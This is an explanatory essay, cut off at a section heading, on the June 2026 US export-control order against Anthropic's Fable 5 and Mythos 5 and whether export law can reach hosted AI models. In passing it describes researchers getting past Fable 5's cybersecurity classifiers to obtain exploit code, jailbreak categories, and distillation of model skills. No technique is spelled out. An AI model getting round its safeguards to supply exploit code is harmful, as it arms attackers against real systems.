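# Can export controls target a dangerous AI capability that many models already share?

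## What happened in June 2026, and what is an export control?

On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models, that it needed a government licence before any foreign person could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Officials had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards that keep Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks, and Fortune (2026) reported that they maintained the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities. Anthropic replied that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already had the capabilities the bypass had revealed.

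*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) described the order as the first use of US export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Commerce withdrew the order eighteen days later, and Anthropic repeated its point about other models that same day. Whether that point defeats the case for an export control depends on what the control was for, and answering that requires some background on how export controls work.

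### How export controls work

An export control is a law that requires government permission to send or release certain goods, software or technology to foreign places or persons. Many governments have such laws, which usually list the items of concern, group the possible destinations, and require the exporter to apply to a government office for a licence.

In the United States, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern exports of civilian items that also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). According to BIS guidance to industry (2024), whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item's control status, its destination, who will receive it, and what the recipient will use it for. An advanced graphics chip bound for China is the usual modern example.

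A licence requirement is not formally a ban, because the exporter can apply to BIS and may get approval. But the transfer is unlawful until BIS approves it, so a requirement that covers many recipients at once can work as a ban as soon as it takes effect.

BIS publishes lists of controlled items and restricted parties that any exporter can look up. It can also write privately to a single company, in what is called an is-informed letter, to say that the company now needs a licence for a particular transaction. BIS specifies in the letter which items or activities it covers, how to apply and how officials will review applications. A company that goes ahead without permission faces the same administrative and criminal penalties as for any other breach of the EAR.

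Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Those letters concern particular customers with possible links to weapons of mass destruction, and they often come before a broader public rule. Commerce can act quickly this way, but only the recipient knows the standard unless the text leaks. Bloomberg published Anthropic's leaked letter on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

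An export does not have to cross a border. Under the definition in BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024), releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to the country where that person most recently gained citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a deemed export. For example, if a laboratory in California shows controlled chip designs to a visiting German engineer, it has exported them to Germany under this definition. The definition does not cover object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs and people cannot easily read.

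According to BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, the term "foreign person" covers tourists, students, businesspeople and researchers, but not naturalised citizens, green-card holders, refugees or people with asylum. Ordinarily, a laboratory needs a licence to share technology with a foreign person only if it would need one to send the same technology to that person's country. But in its letter to Anthropic, Commerce applied the licence requirement to every destination and every foreign person, whether Canadian or Russian.

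### One model in two configurations

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are hosted models, which run on servers that belong to Anthropic or to a cloud provider. Users receive the model's replies but not its weights (the learned numbers that make it work), its architecture or its source code. Lawyers therefore dispute whether using such a model is an export at all. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download and run them. The developer of a hosted model can switch it off for everyone in an evening or change its protections overnight, but nobody can do either to copies of an open-weight model that people already have.

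Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, meaning measures that keep a model from giving harmful help. Anthropic described Mythos 5 in its launch post as "the same underlying model as Fable 5", with the safeguards lifted in some areas. In the system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, it called the pair "two configurations" of a single new model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with its safeguards on. It provided Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards off, to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers in Project Glasswing, a programme it runs in collaboration with the US government.

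At launch, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world, and that without safeguards people could misuse Fable 5's cybersecurity abilities to cause serious damage. So the two sides disagreed about how much dangerous capability the bypass had made available, not about whether the underlying model was dangerous in the wrong hands.

Anthropic trained Fable 5 to decline dangerous requests. As a further safeguard, it runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and replies. When a classifier flags a query about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is notified. The same happens with suspected distillation, which means copying a model's skills by training another model on its answers. At launch, Anthropic said these switches to the weaker model happened in under 5% of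 sessions. It also keeps all traffic on the two models for 30 days to study attacks that unfold over many requests.

Anthropic set the cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent, including some routine defensive work, and called this extra blocking a safety margin. If a user gets slightly past the classifiers, the requests that get through should still be harmless. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that it would annoy people with legitimate work to do.

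A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic added a milder category in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), its account of the episode, published on the day the controls ended. This category covers bypasses that get no further than the safety margin or a little beyond it, and Anthropic placed the reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 there. At launch, Anthropic had conceded that it could probably never rule out universal jailbreaks. It said it aimed to keep jailbreaks narrow or very expensive to find, and to catch the people using them through monitoring.

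### From release to restoration

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. It had told the government the release date several times beforehand, and the government had not objected, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

The trouble began when researchers at Amazon, a cloud provider and major investor in Anthropic, prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon took the finding to the administration on the evening of Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. As Nolan noted, it remains unclear whether Amazon ran its tests on its own initiative or at the White House's request.

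Accounts of Friday 12 June differ mainly on whether Anthropic had a real chance to fix the problem before the order came, though they could all be partly true. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic described a call at 1 p.m. Eastern Time in which the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, later wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

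The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time. (The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable* gives the time as early on 13 June, which is the same moment in Indian time.) Bloomberg News saw a copy and reported its terms in a story carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick required Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export of the models, threatened civil and criminal penalties, and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. He cited a provision of ECRA on emerging technology and a rule on foreign military intelligence, but lawyers doubt that either covers the use of a hosted model.

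The letter did not bar Americans from using the models. But the order took effect at once, Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, and the restriction also covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for every customer, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access. When Amodei told Lutnick that evening that the company could not have the model out under such terms, Lutnick replied "That's the point", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3*. If the report is accurate, the order was meant to shut the models down worldwide, and the nationality restriction was only the means available under export law.

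Commerce had few other ways to intervene. An executive order of 2 June had set up a way for AI developers to work with the government before releasing their most capable models, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this mechanism is voluntary. Anthropic said in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent and "grounded in technical facts". It objected that the export control order was neither.

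Two weeks of talks followed. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, Legion LegalTech, sued to overturn the order. On Friday 26 June Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter, first reported in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). It allowed the company to supply Mythos 5, the configuration with fewer safeguards, to more than 100 American institutions, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick wrote that he had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these trusted partners. He left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* states.

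Commerce lifted the controls on both models on Tuesday 30 June, after Anthropic trained an improved classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Lutnick's letter set conditions, and that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models and to inform it of any malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

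Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, first on Anthropic's own services, with the big cloud platforms to follow. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed wider access.

Secondary accounts are imprecise about these intervals. By Anthropic's own dates, the controls lasted from 12 to 30 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, rounds this down to two weeks, while Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, says access ended about three weeks before the controls did. Mayer Brown puts one week between Lutnick's first two letters, but they were two weeks apart.

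### A control on a capability, or on a safeguard

Two different judgements could lie behind this sequence of events, and the force of Anthropic's answer depends on which of them Commerce made.

Commerce may have been controlling a capability. On that reading, officials decided that the model underneath Fable 5 finds and exploits software flaws so well that no foreign person should have it without permission, and Amazon's report mattered because it suggested that the public could access this ability. An administration official gave Axios a similar explanation, saying that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. If rival models match Fable 5, a licence requirement for Fable 5 alone does little to keep the capability from anyone. But whether they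 match it depends on whether they are compared with the results in Amazon's report or with the full model, since a rival might reproduce every one of those results and still be much less capable than the full model.

Commerce may instead have been targeting a failed safeguard. The model had the same abilities on 9 June, when its release went ahead without objection, as it had on 12 June. Between those dates, officials learned something new about the safeguard that restricted those abilities. On this reading, the order resembles a product recall, which stands until the maker has repaired the fault. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, "this would have never happened". The abilities of other models would still help to show how serious the failure was, but they would not show that the safeguard worked.

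On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked whether the capability of concern was unique to one developer or model, and whether models that remained unrestricted, including open-weight ones, also had it. They also asked whether anyone had invited Anthropic to pause, restrict or repair the model before the formal order, and what criteria Commerce would use to decide whether to rescind the order.

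## Can an export control attach to a model, to its outputs or to access?

The EAR apply to items, meaning physical goods, software and technology, and to certain things people do with items, such as sending them abroad or releasing them to a foreign person. They don't cover capabilities or safeguards as such, so Commerce had to frame its decision in terms of items and activities, whether it meant to control a capability or to respond to a failed safeguard. To keep foreign persons from gaining an ability to exploit software flaws, an official therefore has to require a licence for something that has the ability or conveys it.

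*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things an export control on a hosted model could attach to: the model's weights, the dangerous content it can produce, and any access to the running model. The choice affects Anthropic's answer about other models, because comparing two sets of weights means comparing everything the two models can do, while comparing outputs may involve only a single piece of exploit code.

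### The two grounds in Lutnick's letter

Lutnick required a licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer "of the Mythos or Fable models", according to the copy Bloomberg News saw. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* lists the acts this covers: sending or taking the model out of the United States, sending it from one foreign country to another, transferring it within a foreign country, and releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States.

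None of these plainly describes a customer in Toronto who types a question to a model on an American server, but Commerce evidently thought the requirement covered that customer. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes Lutnick's second letter, in which he wrote of permitting trusted partners "to access" Mythos 5 and then lifted the licence requirement for exports to them, as though access and export were the same thing.

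One of the two legal grounds he cited was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, a part of ECRA that lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. Commerce had never used this power, according to an export control expert cited in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The statute also sets out an interagency and public notice process for identifying such technologies. The four House members who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June asked whether Commerce had followed that process and, if not, what allowed Commerce to skip it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

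Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, because is-informed letters do not necessarily follow the same process as licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). His answer explains how BIS sends letters, but not how a technology comes to count as "emerging" without the process that Congress prescribed for identifying one. Commerce might say that an interim control exists so that it can act before that process is complete, but Kessler did not make that argument in the exchange that S&P Global reported.

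The other ground was 15 CFR 744.22(b), part of the EAR. It allows BIS to tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports of any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will go to a "military-intelligence end use" or "military-intelligence end user" in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick asserted such a risk but, as Harvard Law Review noted, did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The House members asked him for the factual basis.

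Lutnick used a provision about particular countries to support a worldwide requirement. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported offensive abilities give the worry about foreign military intelligence some basis in the public record, but it finds no precedent for using the provision to cover every foreign person regardless of country or end use.

Commerce's best defence of the wider scope is that the rule also covers diversion, where an item ends up with someone other than its stated recipient. A hosted model has no shipment to follow or warehouse to inspect. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that the only check is account registration, using details such as an email and IP address. A Russian officer could sign up as a Canadian, so a control limited to Russia might stop nobody. But the officer could just as easily sign up as an American, and Lutnick did not require a licence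 for Americans. The same argument would also justify a worldwide licence requirement for almost any hosted service that a foreign military might want.

Both provisions let Commerce require a licence for an export, but neither makes the use of a hosted model an export. Even conclusive evidence about Russian or Chinese intentions would not change that.

### The weights

A model's weights fit export law best. ECRA defines "technology" to include information, in tangible or intangible form, that is necessary for the development, production or use of an item (the EAR use "required" instead of "necessary"). Rozenshtein regards the weights as the actual technology, and according to Harvard Law Review, giving someone access to them is probably a release. People can copy weights, carry them across a border or email them, much as they can with chip designs.

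In June 2026 Commerce's rules still included a control on the weights of advanced models. Commerce had said it would not enforce that control, but it formally rescinded the underlying rule only in November. Lutnick named the models themselves instead of relying on that control. Mayer Brown believes this would be the first time Commerce has treated an AI model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology has included the word "models" since at least 1996, long before anything like Fable 5 existed.

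A licence requirement for the weights would cover copies sent to servers abroad and foreign employees of Anthropic who work with the files. It would not affect customers, who never receive the weights. Rozenshtein points out that the people most affected would include some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem that worried the government. He argues that, over time, such a control would also make it very hard for American developers to recruit foreign talent. Lutnick's second letter removed the difficulty for Mythos 5 by exempting Anthropic's foreign staff.

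Developers could probably tolerate a milder control. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* recommends technology control plans for developers whose foreign employees use unreleased models. Universities, national laboratories and defence contractors already work under such plans, which combine staff screening, logs, security measures, training and audits.

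A control on the weights would not have covered what happened in June, when Amazon's researchers typed prompts into Fable 5 without having its weights. A foreign user could have done the same however tightly Commerce controlled them. The weights still matter most to anyone worried about the underlying capability, because someone who holds them can run the model without any classifier and retrain it for other purposes. But a control on the weights could not easily distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5, which share an underlying model and which Lutnick treated differently in his second letter.

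### The outputs

Unlike its weights, a model's answers reach the user. If an answer is itself controlled technology, Commerce need not show that the model was exported.

Rozenshtein describes how export controls could apply to a model's outputs. The EAR already cover some equipment and software for conducting cyberattacks, and their definition of technology includes information necessary for the development or use of such items. If a model explains to someone abroad how to build or operate one of them, the explanation arguably falls within that definition, and the developer has exported it.

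Just Security reaches the same conclusion with more confidence, both for the EAR and for the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules on military items. Under either set of rules, control depends on what the information enables, regardless of whether an engineer or an AI model produced it. For example, a detailed schematic of a missile guidance system would be equally dangerous whether it appeared in a chat window or a leaked document.

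The Law Reform Institute tested whether publicly available frontier models from four leading American developers can produce information of this kind. It worked with an expert whose earlier work for the State Department office that administers the ITAR included analysing which items those rules cover. The questions were straightforward, used no jailbreaks, and covered several categories of the US Munitions List, the official list of military items. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category.

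That result shows that the problem exists, but not how large it is. The institute called the work a proof of concept, not a full benchmark, and nobody built anything to check whether the answers were correct. The institute also kept the categories secret to avoid giving readers a guide to evading the rules, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests or tell whether any category was close to the cybersecurity work at issue with Fable 5. The finding concerns the ITAR, whereas Lutnick acted under the EAR. Still, if four developers' models gave such answers to plain questions, a rule that treated every controlled answer as an unlicensed export would put much of the industry in breach, with or without a jailbreak.

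Harvard Law Review raises two objections to defending the June order with Rozenshtein's theory. First, Lutnick imposed the requirement on two named models, without mentioning outputs or identifying any controlled item that the models' answers would help someone develop. Second, the outputs did not exist yet, so Commerce was at most controlling potential access to them, and BIS has said that potential access is not a release.

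The first objection is sound, but it applies only to this letter, and Commerce could write a better one. The second is weaker than it seems, because every licence requirement covers future acts. An engineer, for example, needs permission before emailing controlled designs that she has not yet drawn. Commerce could likewise require a licence for any future answer that contains a specified kind of exploit code. A ban on all answers, on the grounds that a few might contain such code, would be much harder to defend.

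Rozenshtein also sees this difficulty. He thinks Commerce would have to justify a ban on all foreign access as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's filters did not reliably block the controlled answers. The legal case for restricting the whole model would then depend on whether the safeguards worked, which Anthropic and the government disputed.

The theory also places a heavy burden on developers. The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control" the sending of items abroad. The user who asks the question is the recipient, so Just Security concludes that the exporter of a hosted model's answers is most plausibly the company that developed the model and gave the user access. Civil liability for export violations is strict, meaning that the government need not show intent or carelessness, so a company could be liable even if a user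 obtained the answer through a jailbreak.

To comply, the company would have to classify its model's answers in real time. An expert may need hours to decide whether one technical document is controlled, and the result depends on who receives the document. Just Security gives the example of a transfer that might need no licence if it went to a Canadian in Canada, might be a deemed export if it went to a South African in the United States, and might be illegal if it went to a Russian in Russia. A company that hosts a model has no reliable way to know a user's nationality or location. It would also have to judge whether each answer only repeated published information, which export law generally does not control.

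A developer could avoid the risk by blocking whole fields, but this would make the model much less useful to legitimate users, because the controlled lists cover aerospace, advanced manufacturing and many other fields. Just Security instead proposes strict expectations for the most sensitive technologies and looser ones for the rest, because safety filters will sometimes fail and perfect compliance is probably unachievable.

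### Access to the running model

The June order cut off every foreign user, whatever they wanted to ask, and only a control on access would do that. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as an expansion of laws on technology transfers to cover "mere usage". As Reddie puts it, the weights of a hosted model stay in the United States, and access to a capability crosses the border without possession of the technology.

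A foreign person's use of the model inside the United States is a deemed export only if it amounts to a "release", a term BIS explained in a 2016 rule. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS said that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it does not "reveal" the technology. A Fable 5 user sees only replies, and Harvard Law Review calls it a considerable stretch to treat a reply as a release of the model.

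The control's reach depends on how Commerce classifies Fable 5. If the model is software running on a server, the control seems not to cover foreign persons in the United States, because the deemed-export rule does not apply to object code. If the model is technology, Commerce has to show that the model's replies reveal that technology.

For users abroad, the question is whether Anthropic sends them anything that the EAR control. Mayer Brown points to three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which support the position that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Businesses rely on these opinions widely, and BIS still has them on its website. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's reasoning that a provider of rented computing power "is not shipping or transmitting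 any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Cloud companies have organised their compliance around this understanding for nearly twenty years, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

Commerce could fairly answer that BIS did not have anything like Fable 5 in mind. A customer who rents computing power gets back the results of a program they chose to run, whereas a customer who prompts Fable 5 gets text or code that the model composed, which may include things the customer could never have worked out alone. This difference is real, but it lies in what the customer receives, so it supports controlling outputs more than controlling access.

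The government has a stronger reply based on distillation. If a foreign laboratory can copy a model's skills from its answers, then access gradually reveals the technology, and anyone who provides access is releasing it. Anthropic would find this awkward to dispute because it has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have extracted capabilities from its models this way.

*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that officials acted partly because a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. The report had a single source, though, and Anthropic says the government never raised the matter.

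Harvard Law Review answers the distillation argument with a comparison to object code. A skilled person can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct source code from object code, but the EAR exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. If sharing a compiled program doesn't count as releasing its source code despite that possibility, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat count as a release of the model.

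The comparison is imperfect because the regulation expressly excludes object code but does not mention the answers of AI models. But distillation is also a poor match for Commerce's order. Distillation takes a massive number of queries, which might justify controls on bulk collection but hardly on a Canadian office that uses the model to draft documents. The fix made before the controls ended was a classifier against the technique in Amazon's report, and it would do little to stop a laboratory from collecting ordinary answers.

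Kessler told the House hearing that BIS had acted on "the risks of the dissemination of the model". That describes the government's purpose, but the word "dissemination" does not establish whether anyone exported anything.

Other laws cover services more directly. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the president can restrict transactions in which foreigners have an interest, and the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud-based services. But IEEPA bars controls on "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. Another option, an executive order on foreign threats to American communications technology, was written for imports, according to Harvard Law Review. The Treasury also has no close equivalent of the is-informed letter, which let Commerce act within a day.

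### The Remote Access Security Act and the chip rule of November 2026

Congress had begun to deal with remote access before the dispute over Fable 5. On 12 January 2026 the U.S. House of Representatives passed the *Remote Access Security Act* by 369 votes to 22. The bill would amend ECRA to let Commerce regulate remote access as well as exports, re-exports and in-country transfers, and would extend the penalties to match. It defines remote access as access by a foreign person, through a network connection, to a controlled item that is physically somewhere else. The Commerce Secretary must also determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

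The wording would probably cover hosted models. The weights on Anthropic's servers could count as the item, and a customer in Canada would be a foreign person accessing it over the internet. The same seems true of a foreign engineer in San Francisco who used a server in another state. Commerce would no longer have to argue that either had received a release.

The bill has not become law. The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* lists the bill's last step as referral to the Senate Banking Committee, and in November 2026 WilmerHale described it as not yet enacted. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version in December 2025. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence legislation. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* does not list the Remote Access Security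 Act among them.

Critics of the June order take the bill as evidence that Commerce lacked the power it used. Mayer Brown reads it as a judgement by legislators that BIS needs more authority to control remote access. Office of Senator McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), which announced the Senate version, noted that ECRA "does not explicitly address" remote access. On its own, the legislators' view is fairly weak evidence of what the 2018 statute allows, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that already exists. BIS's own advocacy for the bill, which WilmerHale reports, is stronger evidence, because BIS apparently assumed that it needed a change in the statute.

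BIS has since gone further without waiting for Congress, issuing a rule in mid-November 2026 on remote access to advanced AI chips. The rule took effect on 19 November. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter needs a licence for covered chips if it knows they are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or certain other countries. If a data centre that already has the chips later starts providing such access, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs authorisation.

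WilmerHale questions whether the statute supports every part of this rule, but its licence requirement follows a chip that has crossed or will cross a border. The June order did not identify any exported object to which a condition on later use could attach. Fable 5 ran on servers, and the government never objected to their location. Commerce could not have reached Anthropic's customers simply by copying the chip rule's method.

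### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the June order, might have obtained a court ruling on this question. It filed *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States* (No. 1:26-cv-02225) in the federal court in Washington and signalled that it would seek an injunction, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA, and that the model and its outputs were informational materials.

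Commerce withdrew the order a week later, and Legion then voluntarily dropped its claims (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026). The case ended without a decision on whether access to a hosted model is an export.

Commerce kept its interpretation when it withdrew the order. In the letter of 30 June, Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for the export or deemed export of the models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). That wording implies one had been required before. At the July hearing, a member of Congress asked Kessler how the government could compel the next developer to cooperate with a voluntary programme. He replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

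## How has export law treated knowledge that had already spread?

Even if Commerce can require a licence for access to a hosted model, Anthropic's answer about other models would still defeat the June order if export law forbade controls on things that people can easily get elsewhere. US law has several rules about availability, the oldest dating from the Cold War. Each requires a different comparison, and none depends only on whether another American company offers something similar.

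### Availability in the Export Control Reform Act

In ECRA's opening statement of policy, now section 4811 of title 50, Congress wrote that controls the United States imposes without its allies are generally less effective for items "widely available from foreign sources" (U.S. Code, *Export Control Reform*, 2019). It added that the government should limit unilateral controls to protecting specific national security and foreign policy interests. The U.S. Code's *Statement of policy* lists no amendment to this wording since 2018.

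The paragraph discourages some controls without forbidding them. Commerce could satisfy it by naming a specific interest, such as keeping exploit code away from Russian military intelligence. Congress also mentioned only foreign sources. OpenAI is American, so GPT-5.5 does not help Anthropic here, though a sufficiently capable Chinese model would.

Anthropic could make a stronger argument from the statement's first paragraph. It allows controls only to the extent necessary to restrict items that would make a "significant contribution to the military potential" of other countries, or to further American foreign policy significantly. A foreign military that can already get the same exploit code from another model, American or Chinese, gains little from Fable 5. But the paragraph does not mention substitutes, so the argument would depend on the words "necessary" and "significant".

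Congress gave the statement some force by allowing officials to use their powers only to further all of its objectives. But those objectives, which include preserving American military superiority, keeping American companies competitive and adapting to new threats, often conflict. A company would also struggle to enforce them in court, because ECRA largely exempts Commerce's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency.

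The rules on emerging technology, one of the two grounds in Lutnick's letter, deal with availability more directly. Under section 4817(a), officials from several agencies identify the technologies that are essential to national security. The U.S. Code requires them to take three things into account:

- how far foreign countries have developed the technology
- how a control might affect its development in the United States
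- how effective a control would be in limiting its spread to foreign countries

The first factor concerns a whole field, such as AI models that find software flaws, so officials would look at the state of that field in China and elsewhere rather than compare Fable 5 with a particular rival. GPT-5.5 is more relevant to the third factor, because a licence requirement for one company's model does little to limit the spread of a technology if foreigners can subscribe to another company's equivalent. But officials only have to consider these factors, and may still choose a control that scores badly on all three.

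Commerce may never have carried out the identification process for Fable 5. Kessler told Congress that the order had not needed interagency review. Section 4817(b)(1) authorises controls on technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and it mentions interim controls, such as telling a person that they need a licence, as one way to impose them. That wording fits poorly with the possible defence that an interim control can come before identification. If officials never identified the technology, they skipped the one step at which this part of ECRA required them to consider its spread.

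Congress also expected other countries to join these controls. The State Department must propose any technology identified this way to the international groups that coordinate export controls. If a group has not listed the technology after three years, the responsible agency may decide whether national security still justifies the American control. So Congress was willing to let the United States control a technology alone for some time, even while foreign suppliers could still sell it.

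### Foreign availability

Western governments learned early in the Cold War that an embargo by one country achieves little if the buyer can go to another. In 1949, the United States and its allies set up a Coordinating Committee (COCOM) to agree on what to withhold from communist countries. American law later let companies argue that a control had become ineffective because foreign suppliers offered the same thing. Export lawyers call this foreign availability, and the procedure for claiming it is still in Part 768 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

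In BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, a claimant has to show four things about the alternative item:

- **It is available in fact.** The country of concern makes the item itself or can get it from a third country.
- **It comes from a non-US source.** The supplier is outside the jurisdiction of the United States.
- **There is enough of it.** The quantity would make the American control ineffective. For a country such as China or Russia, that means enough to meet its military needs.
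- **It is of comparable quality.** The item resembles the controlled one in function, technological approach, performance, maintainability and service life, and in anything else that bears on the purpose of the control.

However good GPT-5.5 is at finding software flaws, it fails the second test because OpenAI is an American company. The test exists because Commerce cannot order a foreign supplier to stop selling, but it could have sent OpenAI a letter like Anthropic's the next morning. If two American companies offer the same capability and only one needs a licence, the control is uneven, but the government can still make it effective by requiring a licence from the other.

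A Chinese open-weight model would be a better candidate because it comes from a foreign source and China can get it. Anyone can copy the weights at almost no cost, so the question of quantity would probably depend on whether the foreign military has enough chips to run the model at the scale it needs.

The remaining criterion, quality, depends on what the control is for. A fairly modest foreign model might match the results in Amazon's report without matching the full model. Lutnick did not say in his letter whether he wanted to withhold those results or the full model, so a claimant could not have known what to prove.

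Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, wrote in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that many foreign and open-weight systems would match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "within months". That prediction would not be enough under Part 768, which requires an alternative that a country can get now. Moussouris also serves on one of Commerce's technical advisory committees, which BIS allows to certify foreign availability in their fields. Once BIS opens an assessment based on such a certification, the Commerce Secretary has 90 days to decide.

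A company that files its own claim may wait longer. It can ask BIS at any time to remove a control, or ask for reconsideration within 90 days of being denied a licence. BIS accepts evidence such as foreign catalogues, manuals, technical articles and eyewitness accounts. It also asks how far the foreign item relies on American technology, which could weaken a claim based on a foreign model distilled from an American one. The Secretary has four months from the start of the assessment to decide, whereas the dispute over Fable 5 lasted eighteen days.

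If a claim of foreign availability succeeds, the Secretary must remove the national security control or approve the licence, unless there is a foreign policy reason to refuse or the president overrides the finding. To override it, the president must determine that the absence of the control would harm national security, and must then negotiate with the governments of the supplying countries to end the availability. Negotiation suits machine tools, because a foreign government can stop its factories from selling them, but it would do nothing about copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

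It is doubtful that Part 768 applied to the June order. It covers items only to the extent that the government controls them for national security, and it treats foreign policy controls separately. Lutnick spoke of national security, but he relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence end users, which may not count as a national security control under Part 768.

The text is also badly out of date. It was still on the BIS website in late June 2026, while the order was in force. It refers to the "former COCOM regime", and its list of controlled countries includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which have been NATO members since 2004. It is based on the Export Administration Act of 1979, most of which Congress repealed in 2018 when it passed ECRA. ECRA kept existing export regulations in force and told Commerce to establish a process for assessing comparable foreign items, with "a mechanism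 to address that disparity". It did not require Commerce to lift a control that fails the assessment.

### The exclusion for published technology and software

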